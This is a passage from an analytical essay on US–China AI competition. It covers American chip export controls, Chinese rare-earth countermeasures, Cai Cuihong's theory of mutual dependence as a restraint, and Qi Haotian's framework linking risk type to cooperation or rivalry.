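In Trump's first term, officials dealt with companies and transactions one at a time, asking who might obtain a given technology. If they distrusted a company, they could put it on the Entity List, block its investment or refuse an export license. Large models did not yet exist, and AI was one strategic technology among several.

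The Biden administration paid more attention to what limits a country's AI capability. Officials looked for points in the production chain where a restriction would lower that limit: chip design, manufacturing, software tools, high-bandwidth memory and model training. In Cai's view, their target had become China's entire process for building frontier AI.

In Trump's second term, the United States also began competing with China for AI customers in other countries. America's AI Action Plan, published in 2025, calls for exporting the full American "stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to allies and partners. A foreign bank or hospital that builds its systems on American products will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones later. Cai also thought this administration relied more on executive discretion and deal-making than Biden's had. She said all three administrations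 regarded China as their most important competitor in AI.

Biden's officials had promised a "small yard", but Cai observed that it kept growing as they added chips, equipment, software and memory. The rules support her observation. In October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the government required exporters to give notice of some chips just below the restricted performance level. In December 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and clarified its controls on some keys that unlock software tools.

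A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, three months after the interview, extended the controls to cover renting chips as well as owning them. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

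According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit on rented compute is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. The model in the earlier rough calculation, which took about 17 days to train on 10,000 chips, would take more than seven months on 760. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute to run a business abroad, but would struggle to train a frontier model within the limit.

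The US has also loosened the controls at times. Officials exempted consumer chips in 2023 and opened the way for sales of the H200 in January 2026. The November rule also formally abolished most of Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the government had never enforced. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the long-term trend is clear but the controls have expanded "in fits and starts", which is a fairer description than steady escalation.

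### Wu Xinbo on the broader contest

Wu Xinbo's account grew out of the tariff war. At a Fudan seminar in May 2025, shortly after the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, he said that a first phase of rivalry, mostly over trade, had ended. According to China Focus' *Fudan Scholars*, he expected a broader next phase, in which competition over semiconductors would intensify and the dispute would spread to China's service sector and exchange rate. Both governments would court Latin America, Southeast Asia, Europe and the Middle East. As tariffs lost their effect, Washington might turn to alliances, diplomatic pressure and Taiwan.

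Wu also conceded that Beijing had mishandled Trump's first term by rushing into negotiations and not using rare earths or access to its market as leverage. Rare earths are 17 metals needed for, among other things, the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply.

Beijing used its own export controls in 2025. Wu wrote that November in the Chinese edition of *Global Times* that the September 29 rule on companies half owned by listed parties in effect added thousands of Chinese firms to the Entity List. China retaliated in early October, and the two sides reached a deal by the end of the month. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025), Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year, while China suspended its October export controls and agreed to general licenses for sales of rare earths,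 graphite and three other minerals to American users. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, also reports a 10 percent American tariff cut and notes that China's controls served as both a countermeasure and a bargaining chip.

Washington had assumed that China was more exposed because it sold more to the United States than it bought. In an interview published in January 2026 by *World Affairs*, a magazine whose publisher comes under China's foreign ministry, Wu argued that vulnerability depends more on "irreplaceability", as Pekingnology translated it in *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026). An exporter that loses a customer grows more slowly or finds another, but a factory has to stop if it can't get a component from anyone else. American chip controls are based on the same reasoning about components that can't be replaced.

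An official magazine is likely to favor a story of Chinese success, but the exchange of suspensions is on the public record. China's gains were modest. It mostly recovered the position it had held before September 29, and the chip controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in place. This kind of leverage also weakens with use. CEIBS's *China's real rare earth trump card*, a commentary from a Shanghai business school, warned that the harsher the restrictions, the sooner alternatives would appear. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a $12 billion reserve of rare earths and other critical minerals, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Project Vault and the Upstream Turn in U.S.–China Competition*.

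By May, after the Beijing summit, Wu thought Washington had stopped promoting decoupling. He credited Chinese strength and struggle for this, not American goodwill. But in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, Wu (2026) also expected China hawks and the midterm elections to cause trouble. Washington evidently wanted stable relations and tighter chip controls in the same month. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the November chip rule appeared days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

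### What they advise China to do

Cai and Wang Biye describe a war, but they do not recommend retaliation. They want China to invest in core technologies, look for fields in which it can lead, and protect its research better. They also want it to stay open to cooperation, guard against complete decoupling, and take a larger part in global technology governance.

In the Guancha interview, Cai warned that American pressure would not automatically make Chinese AI stronger. If companies duplicated one another's work or settled for inferior substitutes, the gap could become entrenched. She said China had to work on basic research, frontier models, industrial use and foreign markets at the same time. It should also build a stronger community of developers around its open-weight models, decide technology by technology how much to publish, and improve its licenses, patents and records of where a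 technology came from. She advised Beijing to offer itself to France, Japan and other middle powers as one more supplier, rather than try to replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

Wu gives retaliation a much larger role. In the *Global Times* column he argued that the struggle takes place in the bilateral relationship, but that China's strength rests on its domestic base and its leverage comes from third countries. He concluded that China should strengthen research and its domestic market and expand in Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, which would give it more ways to answer American pressure. He wants China to stay ready to fight, but he also favors a broad bargain with Washington. Cai mentions China's position in rare earths as a potential constraint on the American AI supply chain, but she does not propose exploiting it.

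### The security case for the controls

American officials justify the controls on grounds of national security, and their case is stronger than Cai and Wang Biye acknowledge. The same chips can train a chatbot or a model that picks out military targets or finds weaknesses in an enemy's software. A finished model is a set of files that a company can quickly give to an army, and foreign inspectors would be unlikely to detect the transfer. China's policy of military–civil fusion also encourages civilian firms to work with the armed forces. A ban on sales to the army alone would therefore be easy to evade. This reasoning can explain why the controls expanded from named firms to the whole process of building AI, even if American officials had no fear of decline.

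Cai and Wang Biye write that Chinese advances in hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare and automated battlefield management have gradually given China the means to counter American joint operations. They offer this as a cause of American anxiety, but it would also give a defense planner in Washington a good reason to restrict chip exports.

Rhodium Group reports a newer argument, made by the AI company Anthropic and many hawks, that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI systems can build their own successors without human help. They add that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and others expect AI to develop more gradually. They think tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

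The details of the rules give some indication of which motive is behind them. The November 2026 rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat, as one would expect of a security policy. The January rule on the H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is harder to classify. It requires controls on military use and screening of customers, but it also limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume that American customers receive. An army could do a good deal with a small fraction of that volume, so the cap does more to keep the United States ahead than to keep chips from the Chinese military.

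Cai and Wang Biye's stronger example is a laptop that Huawei released in 2024, with an Intel processor that could run AI programs. Washington then revoked the licenses under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei, though a laptop processor has little military value. The November 2026 rule is also openly intended to make it harder for any company headquartered in a country of concern to train advanced models, whatever the models are for.

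American law makes the motives of security and primacy nearly inseparable. Cai and Wang Biye point out that the Export Control Reform Act treats leadership in innovation and manufacturing as part of national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's mission statement likewise includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". An official who sincerely defends security under such a law can therefore also be defending American primacy.

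Cai's interview also suggests that fear does not drive every part of the American government equally. She said that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies think about worst cases, while the Treasury focuses on capital and the State Department considers whether allies will follow. The Commerce Department has to weigh security against lost markets. These priorities can shift. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it.

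### What the comparison with war explains

Companies and countries in an ordinary economic rivalry try to sell to each other's customers. Even a protectionist government promotes its own exports while keeping foreign goods out. Export controls make American firms turn buyers away. Cai and Wang Biye call the policy a modern form of mercantilism, but a mercantilist government would have wanted the chips sold. Refusing the sale makes sense only if the government cares more about limiting the rival's strength than about its own firms' income, and the comparison with war captures this well. Such refusals can also last for decades in peacetime. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc through a joint embargo committee, CoCom, without fighting the Soviet Union.

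The comparison has been less useful as a forecast. In 2025 Cai and Wang Biye expected Trump's second administration to increase the pressure under all four strategies. They were partly right about investment. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would make Americans report some foreign technology deals and would ban others, but according to Wu, Washington agreed at the Beijing summit to let China invest more in non-sensitive industries. The administration loosened chip rules in January and tightened them in November. Cai and Wang also expected it to attract more foreign talent, but by August 2026 Cai was listing uncertainty over visas among the constraints on American AI. Wu's description of 2025 as a period of alternating fighting and talking fits these events better.

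China now uses the same tools. Its October 2025 export controls applied to foreign manufacturers outside China, as Rhodium Group notes, and in February 2026 it banned exports with possible military uses to 20 Japanese firms and restricted what companies in other countries could sell them. In June, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026), Chinese scientists drew up a list of technologies that might benefit from export restrictions. By Cai and Wang Biye's definitions, these are strategies of denial. The rare earth controls of October 2025 are closer to Schelling's idea of coercion than anything on the American list, because Beijing wanted Washington to withdraw a particular rule and eased the pressure once Washington suspended it. A declining power's fear of losing its primacy cannot explain why China, a rising power, uses these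 tools too.

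## Mutual dependence as a restraint on conflict: Cai Cuihong's theory

Later in 2025, Cai Cuihong published a theory of why the US–China rivalry, which she had compared to a war, might never become one. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, Cai (2025) accepted that AI intensifies the competition between the two countries. But she argued that AI also connects them through trade, shared dangers and contact between researchers, and that these ties restrain the competition.

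### The trap

The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. In his 2017 book *Destined for War*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison generalized this remark, arguing that when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, the strain between them makes war likely. He counted 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war, though other scholars dispute his choice of cases.

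The claim resembles the power transition theory in Cai's "war" article but gives more weight to misjudgment. The ruling power sees the rising power's growth as a threat and takes precautions. The rising power reads those precautions as an attempt to keep it down, and responds in a way that confirms the ruling power's fears. Cai concluded that AI both speeds up this cycle and interrupts it.

### How AI strengthens states

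Cai uses "empowerment" to mean that AI adds to the kinds of power governments already have. Her military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 to analyze images with machine learning. It raised the rate of target identification from about 30 an hour to 80. Swarms of cheap drones could wear down aircraft carriers or air defenses, and a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it politically easier to use force. *Escaping the Trap* (Cai and Zhang, 2024) had already described how both countries were speeding up work on intelligent weapons. In the economy, computing power and data become strategic resources, much as oil and steel were. Officials can also use predictive models to notice an epidemic, a downturn or social unrest sooner.

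According to Cai, these gains drive contests over technical resources, rules and narratives. The contest over resources is the most unequal, because the United States and its allies control more than 90 percent of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment. In the contest over rules, American companies and agencies spread voluntary standards through the market, the European Union legislates, and China combines state regulation at home with digital projects and governance proposals for developing countries. The contest over narratives concerns who gets to define "safe" or "risky" AI, and whose values search engines and news feeds carry to foreign users. This part of the argument is the least developed, since Cai offers no measure of how far such systems have changed foreign opinion.

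She sees four ways in which AI could make the trap more dangerous:

- A lead in AI compounds, so the balance of power might shift within years instead of decades.
- Neither government can measure the other's models as the Cold War powers could count missiles by satellite.
- Americans fear that their lead is running out, while the Chinese fear that controls will shut them out for good, and both fears favor acting early.
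- A civilian advance in image recognition or logistics can soon serve an army, so neither side can show that its progress is harmless.

### How AI disrupts the old order

Cai uses "disruption" for changes that weaken governments' control over international politics. Deepfakes and automated hacking let one state attack another without declaring war or crossing a border, which makes it hard to tell when a war has begun. Companies also gain influence. The US Army signed a contract worth up to $10 billion with the software company Palantir in 2025, and commercial satellite and cloud firms have played a large part in the war in Ukraine. No single country or company leads in all three of chips, models and applications, which makes it harder for anyone to dominate AI. The technology also makes economies and researchers more dependent on one another.

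Only some of these changes favor peace. Cai counts covert cyberattacks and drone strikes among the reasons for striking first, because a state that could lose its communications in the opening minutes of a war has a motive not to wait. She also lists the contest over standards under both effects. So "disruption" does not always lead to restraint, and her case for restraint depends mainly on the ties between the two countries.

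### Economic, security and community ties

The economic restraint is that AI companies in each country rely on parts, customers and skills in others, so a complete break would also damage whoever caused it. Cai expects leaders to consider the lasting harm to growth, supply chains and the movement of skilled people as well as the likely military result. In the "war" article, Cai and Wang Biye had cited a 2019 World Bank estimate that disrupted supply chains could reduce global income by $1.4 trillion and push more than 30 million people into poverty.

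Cai quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as evidence that Washington understands this. The commission warned that full decoupling could deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains and access to markets. But in the same passage it recommended targeted decoupling in critical areas, so it feared a complete break but was not reluctant about partial ones. Cai's account of American dependence is also weaker for models than for chips. She writes that American technology giants cannot ignore China's market, data and users, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, and Google and Facebook have done without most Chinese users for over a decade.

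The security restraint comes from dangers that neither government can manage alone, such as automated cyberattacks, faked recordings or a model that escapes control. Cai's example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments acknowledged the risks of frontier AI. She also thinks that safety work in one country gives the other less to fear, because it makes models more transparent and easier to control. This argument is reasonable for chatbots but weaker for military systems, since making a drone swarm easier to control also makes it a better weapon.

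So far, shared danger has been a weak motive for talks. The two governments held no official AI dialogue in the two years after May 2024, even though, as Xiao noted, incidents involving frontier systems were increasing. Cai offered an explanation in May 2026. The danger also gives the two sides a reason to race, because each tries to make itself safe through technological advantage. Without common guardrails, this can leave both less safe.

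The community restraint comes from researchers and programmers. Many Chinese and American engineers use the same code libraries, test their models on the same benchmarks and read each other's papers. Cai calls this community a shock absorber. Its members know roughly what the other country's systems can do, so they can correct exaggerated fears. They may also stay in touch when official channels close.

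Their knowledge doesn't extend to the most dangerous systems. Armies do not publish their targeting software, and the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, so much of the opacity that Cai lists among the causes of misjudgment remains. Politics is also shrinking the community. Zhao and Chen (2026) report that immigrants make up 16 percent of American inventors and produce 23 percent of American patents, but that US talent policy is making joint research harder and pushing networks in key technologies toward rival blocs. In August, Cai told Guancha that Washington was discussing a measure to restrict American firms from hosting Chinese models. If the rivalry can weaken these contacts, they are likely to be weakest when relations are at their worst and the two governments most need them.

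Cai calls the resulting relationship "symbiotic competition". China and the United States compete within a shared system, and their need to keep it working limits how far the competition can go. She expects continued friction without a full cold war. She traces the phrase to a review in *The Economist* of a 2008 book by the historian Niall Ferguson, who had described the financial ties between the two countries. The precedent is awkward because by 2009 Ferguson was writing about the end of that partnership.

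### The chip supply chain as an example

A Chinese cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia chips relies on American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. Mainland China refines rare earths, packages and tests many of the world's chips, and is the largest chip market.

If a war over Taiwan closed TSMC's factories, Nvidia would have very little to sell and the Chinese company would have nothing to buy. The Dutch and Japanese suppliers would lose one of their main customers. No government could replace the factories quickly, so the economic restraint Cai describes is strongest here, where everyone in the chain has a reason to avoid such a war.

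Conquest would not end this dependence. A June 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defense, cites Japan's seizure of Indonesian oil fields in the Second World War. Oil still flows under a new owner if the wells survive, but an army that captured a chip factory would need Dutch spare parts, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of willing engineers to keep it running.

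A war would ruin all the participants, but a selective export ban hurts its target much more than the country that imposes it. If Washington forbids one sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company and leaves the rest of the supply chain alone, Nvidia loses a customer but can sell the chips to someone else as long as demand exceeds supply. The Chinese company has no other source of equal quality. Cai's theory explains why the two governments avoid a complete break, but mutual dependence gives them little reason to hold back from smaller measures.

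Those measures could also weaken the larger restraint. The fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it has to lose if the factories there close.

### Dependence as a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the American political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) described this kind of coercion before the AI boom. They argued that global networks spread power unevenly because most connections run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about its rivals (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

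The state needs legal authority over the companies at the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies had both for the messaging system that banks use for international payments. On the internet, Washington could gather information through American companies but lacked the institutions to require them to cut other countries off.

The United States meets both conditions for chips. The foreign direct product rule gives it jurisdiction over many chips made abroad, and the Commerce Department has a licensing system to enforce the rule. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that the advantage exists within a "contained system", which suggests that the target must be unable to leave easily. An American ban would do little harm to a Chinese company that could buy equally good chips elsewhere.

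Cai is familiar with the argument. She cites Farrell and Newman in her discussion of empowerment, where control over semiconductor technology gives one state power over another. Later in the same article, she treats the chip supply chain as a source of mutual restraint but does not mention them again. In Terry Wu's April 2026 interview, *AI and New Geopolitics*, she used the term "weaponized interdependence" herself and described the emerging order as lasting competition within deep technological dependence. She evidently believes that dependence is both a weapon and a restraint, but she does not explain how it can be both.

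The events of 2025 suggest one way. In June, according to The Diplomat (2025), the two governments agreed in London that China would ease its controls on critical minerals and the United States its controls on chip technology. The calm lasted about three months. Caixin's *The U.S.-China Rivalry Enters Deeper Waters* (2025) described a new round of conflict from late September, in which the two countries charged port fees on each other's ships, and Washington issued the ownership rule and added more Chinese entities to the Entity List. Another truce followed in November.

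In both rounds, the governments used dependence as a weapon, and the damage this could do probably helped bring about the truce. Dependence restrains conflict here through deterrence, because each government holds back when the other can hurt it, whatever either thinks of the benefits of trade. This requires both to have such a weapon. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States was now finding out how it feels to be the target of such weapons.

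### When dependence restrains and when it provokes

Liberal theorists expect trade to prevent war because fighting would forfeit the gains from trade, while realists expect trade to create vulnerabilities that a state may fight to remove. The American political scientist Dale Copeland thought both could be right, depending on what leaders expect of future trade, as Hu (2021) explains in a review for a Peking University journal. A dependent state has a reason for peace if it expects to keep its access to markets and materials, but if it expects to lose that access, it may fight while it still can, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) saw that year's Russian and Chinese threats as a sign that economic ties can do little to guarantee peace.

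Cai's theory has no such condition, although it contains most of what one would require. She treats anxiety about a closing window of opportunity as a cause of conflict and economic ties as a restraint, but she does not specify which prevails when the ties are strong and their future is insecure. The chip trade is in roughly that state now. Washington opened the way for sales of the H200 in January 2026, but extended its controls to rented compute in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. By Copeland's reasoning, a predictable limit on sales might be less dangerous than larger sales that either government could stop at any time.

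Qi Haotian's framework offers such a condition for security ties, based on the type of risk. Cai sets out the forces for and against conflict at length but does not estimate their relative strength. Her conclusion that war is not inevitable is sound but modest, because a quarter of Allison's cases ended without war. It is much harder to show that AI makes war less likely.

The "war" article raises a further difficulty. The two articles are broadly compatible, since one explains why Washington puts pressure on China and the other explains why the pressure stops short of a complete break. But Cai and Wang Biye had treated dependence mainly as a motive for the pressure. They wrote that the United States tried to move production home or to its allies because it relied on China's place in global supply chains and worried about China's rise within them. They also wrote that trade had long been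 the "ballast" of the relationship, until Trump took office and exchanges came under strain. The close ties between the two economies at that point did not prevent the change in policy. Cai could reply that they prevented something worse. The truces of 2025 give her some support, but it is difficult to prove what would have happened without the ties.

### Two governments trying to depend less

Cai writes that China cannot fully do without American core technology "in the short term", and that no country can quickly leave the shared supply chain. This dependence may not last, because both governments are working to reduce it. The United States committed $52 billion through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and Chinese companies are replacing American processors with their own. If both countries succeed, the economic restraint on conflict will weaken, but so will each country's power to coerce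 the other.

Uneven progress would be more dangerous. A country that ended its dependence first could use its remaining leverage with little fear of retaliation, and its rival would have a reason to act before that happened. Cai does not discuss this case.

Her advice to China would weaken one restraint and strengthen another. She wants China to develop chips, models and data systems under its own control to reduce its exposure to foreign pressure. She also wants it to take a larger part in international research, open-source projects and model testing, partly because greater openness would reduce misjudgment abroad. She recommends promoting Chinese standards through the United Nations, the Belt and Road Initiative and ties with developing countries.

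This combination is defensible. China now depends on the United States for advanced chips more than the United States depends on China for any single part of AI, and a more equal relationship might give Washington more reason for restraint. But American officials are unlikely to see it that way, because the export controls are meant to stop China from making its own advanced chips. Washington could respond to Cai's program by tightening the controls further, which would fit the cycle of fear and precaution that her theory describes.

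## When the type of risk decides between cooperation and rivalry: Qi Haotian's framework

Cai described US–China relations in AI as a single "symbiotic competition". Qi Haotian of Peking University asked more narrowly why the two governments cooperate on some uses of AI and race each other on others. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), Qi (2025) argued that much depends on the kind of risk each use creates.

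Qi thought it too simple to place such relationships on a single scale from competition to cooperation, as scholars usually do. Washington restricts Chinese AI, yet the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2023 and again in 2024 that they should deal with AI's dangers together. US relations with allies don't fit on one scale either. The United States works much more closely on military AI with its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) than with other allies, and it has had friction with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea over lithography machines and chips.

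Qi starts from risk for two reasons. Neural networks are hard to explain and their outputs are hard to predict, so every use of them carries some risk. Governments also put risk at the center of their AI strategies. He accepts that geography, politics and leaders' judgment matter too.

### Two properties of a risk

Qi's first variable is severity, meaning how much harm an AI system could do. Many risk assessments also take account of how likely the harm is:

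expected harm = probability × loss

Qi measures severity only by the loss, because he thinks probability overlaps with his second variable. An unlikely catastrophe is therefore as severe as a likely one. Severe risks arise in defense, power grids, water systems, transport, medicine and the handling of sensitive data, and he also includes large-scale deepfakes. Mild risks are those that regulators or engineers can usually contain, as in shopping recommendations, stock control, teaching software and games.

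The second variable is identifiability, the chance of finding a risk. Programming errors, data leaks and hardware faults are fairly easy to find, because engineers can run tests, audit the data and monitor the system. Other risks appear only when a system interacts with its surroundings, with other systems or with society over many years. Qi puts complex military applications, decision aids and networks of systems in this group, along with gradual effects on ethics and culture. Standard tests early in a system's life are unlikely to catch these risks.

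In Qi's framework, identifiability determines whether governments draw together or apart, and severity determines how strongly. He treats the two as independent, which gives four relations:

| | Severe risk | Mild risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Joint prevention (nuclear risk control) | Joint development (green industry) |
| **Hard to identify** | Racing and confrontation (military modernization, large language models) | Cautious separation (energy use of computing) |

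Two governments that can both see a grave danger will want to control it even if they distrust each other. Qi calls joint prevention "negative" cooperation because it aims to avoid mistakes and doesn't require the two sides to build anything together. They might share information, agree on emergency procedures and keep their leaders in contact. If the danger is mild and engineers know where to look for it, governments can go further and open markets, pay for joint research and let technology move across borders.

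When a severe risk is hard to identify, each side doubts the other's intentions and ability to manage the technology, and fears that the other will gain an advantage and exploit it. Both then strengthen their defenses, restrict technology and recruit partners. When a mild risk is hard to identify, the two sides have no urgent reason to cooperate, and the uncertainty makes contact look unwise. They limit transfers of data and technology and avoid depending on each other, and their rules diverge.

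### The five cases

Qi's example of joint prevention is AI in nuclear forces, where a mistake could be catastrophic. When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they stressed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Qi also points to discussions among officials and scholars about a hotline modeled on the one between Washington and Moscow, and about ways to report AI emergencies.

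Qi places the rest of military modernization largely in the racing category. The Pentagon wants machine learning, image recognition and generative AI to help it coordinate its forces in a war with another great power. Autonomous weapons and AI-run cyber operations could malfunction and start or widen a conflict. The US Navy and Army have warned their personnel that generative models produce convincing falsehoods. The great powers are still tempted to race because each worries about what the others might gain.

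Large language models belong in the same cell. Qi cites American restrictions on Chinese companies, pressure on other countries to choose a side, and American claims that the winner of the AI race will dominate global development. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that was cheap to build and run. According to Qi, the release made Washington more inclined to compete and to control technology.

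Qi places green industry, above all farming, under joint development. AI can monitor crops, direct irrigation and predict pests. The data are not sensitive, and a failure does limited damage. He cites a South Korean program in Kenya, as well as examples from other industries, including a Siemens digital factory in Nanjing and work on smart transport by Chinese and European industry associations.

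His main example of cautious separation is the energy use of computing. In early 2024 the International Energy Agency warned that AI could greatly increase demand for electricity. Qi reasons that this does not directly threaten national security, so governments have little motive to cooperate on building data centers or preventing an energy crisis. More efficient models may not solve the problem, because if computing becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total energy consumption rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

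### When governments disagree about the danger

The table depends on both sides agreeing on how severe a risk is. Qi regards identifiability as fairly objective, because it depends on the technology and where people use it. But judgments of severity also reflect culture, values, institutions and power, so two governments can reach different conclusions about the same system.

If the risk is easy to identify, Qi expects the less worried side to seek cooperation and the more worried side to take precautions. His example is data security, which China and the European Union take more seriously than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The EU and the United States agreed on a replacement only after Washington had improved its protections.

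If the risk is hard to identify, disagreement leads to unequal precautions and more friction. The United States emphasizes keeping autonomous weapons under control, while Russia sees them as a possible game changer and has resisted limits in United Nations talks. Qi thinks this difference could deepen suspicion and make an accidental conflict more likely.

Relations can also move from one cell to another. Better technology and more data may make a hidden risk visible, and a new capability may turn a mild risk into a severe one.

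### An example: criminals using AI

Qi lists AI cyber operations under racing, but he is writing about states and does not discuss criminals. Applying his table to criminals tests it on a new case.

Suppose a gang uses an AI model to find flaws in hospital software, locks patient records in both countries and demands a ransom. The risk is severe, since medicine is on Qi's list, and it is also fairly easy to identify. The hospitals know at once that they have been attacked, the ransom note shows the motive, and investigators can study the code. If the gang used a commercial model, its provider may have a record of the requests. The case therefore belongs under joint prevention.

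Washington has shown interest in this kind of cooperation. It wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and had also suggested that American and Chinese AI laboratories police themselves and share information, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

If hospital computers failed without a ransom note during a crisis over Taiwan, either government might suspect the other's military. Xiao Qian warned that governments may find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. His warning appears in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of the Tsinghua report. In the hospital case, the risk would be severe and hard to identify, and both sides would probably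 build up their cyber forces. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, makes this more likely because no company sees the attacker's requests.

In his chapter of the report, Qi proposed a narrow communication channel for checking whether a dangerous anomaly is real, fake or spreading. The two sides would quickly tell each other when the incident happened, which sector it affected and how confident they were about who was responsible. If each believed the other's answers, the case could move back to joint prevention.

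Smaller crimes belong in the right-hand column. Clumsy fraudulent emails do limited harm and are easy to recognize, so Chinese and American companies could develop filters together. Thousands of small, personalized frauds that victims never notice would be mild but hard to identify, so each country would probably block suspicious foreign services and handle the rest alone.

The example also exposes a weakness in Qi's account of unequal perceptions. If most victims were American, Washington would rate the risk higher than Beijing and would probably ask for help, whereas Qi expects the more worried side to hold back. His prediction works for data transfers, where cooperating means letting more data out and accepting more risk. But cooperation against criminals reduces the risk, so the more worried government has the stronger reason to want it.

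### Do the cases support the framework?

Qi says he chose his cases because they were typical of the relations they illustrate. This is a reasonable way to explain his categories, but it can't show that they are right. A severe, easily identified risk that led to a race would not have been typical of anything in the table, so he would have had no reason to include it.

The examples differ in the countries involved as well as in the risks. The racing examples are mainly about the United States and China. The examples of joint development pair China with Germany, the European Union with Japan, and South Korea with Kenya, which had less reason to race. Their good relations could explain the cooperation just as well as the low risk does.

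A fairer comparison would keep the two countries the same and change only the risk. For China and the United States, the nuclear case fits the framework, but the evidence on mild risks is mixed. Qi would expect the exemption for recommendation systems in the November 2026 chip rule, but not the ban on laptop processors for Huawei.

Allies also seem to respond differently from rivals to the same type of risk. The Five Eyes partners cooperate closely on military AI, presumably including systems whose risks Qi would call severe and hard to identify, and show no sign of racing one another. The table therefore seems to describe how rivals behave, and another theory has to explain why two countries are rivals.

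In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), a study of competition under Trump's second administration, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue sort the relationship by field. They want China and the United States to manage competition in basic research, study risks together, complement each other in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis management in security. Officials would find this easier to apply than Qi's framework, because they usually know which field a project belongs to. But Lu and Cai treat security as one field, whereas Qi can explain why the two militaries might agree on nuclear weapons and still race in almost everything else.

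### Measuring the two variables

To test the framework, researchers would have to rate each risk before they knew how the governments had responded. Qi gives general criteria for both variables but no scale or threshold, and some of his own placements are doubtful.

The energy case is one of them. A utility can easily measure how much electricity a data center consumes. Long-term demand is harder to forecast, but so are AI's effects on farming, which Qi places in the easily identified row. It is also hard to be confident that any hidden risk is mild, because people can't say much about how bad a danger would be before they have identified it. The two variables are therefore less independent than Qi assumes.

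The nuclear case is a bigger problem because it is the framework's best example of rivals cooperating. Qi lists decision aids and connected systems among the sources of hard-to-identify risk, and these are the forms AI would take in nuclear forces. In the 2026 chapter he writes that the problem is not simply who controls the button, because AI sits at many points in complex systems of people and machines. By his own criteria, nuclear AI should be classed under racing.

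"Identifiable" seems to have two meanings. Everyone can recognize the danger of a machine launching nuclear weapons, but few people could find the fault in a warning system that might lead to a launch. The Lima statement required only the first kind of knowledge, while Qi's definition, with its tests and audits, is mostly about the second. Separating the two would let the framework account for the nuclear case, but would make it more complicated. It would also suggest that governments can agree on a principle well before they can check whether anyone is following it.

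Later events fit this reading. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle, which is easy to understand but very hard to verify, covers much of what Qi had classified as racing.

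Nuclear precedents are a limited guide to the rest of AI. In the same issue of the journal, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), warned against modeling AI governance on nuclear control, because the two technologies differ in their properties and in how they affect security, and because a US–Soviet comparison leaves out other countries and actors. Their criticism does not refute Qi's case, which concerns AI inside nuclear systems, but it does count against expecting similar restraint over other kinds of AI, such as language models.

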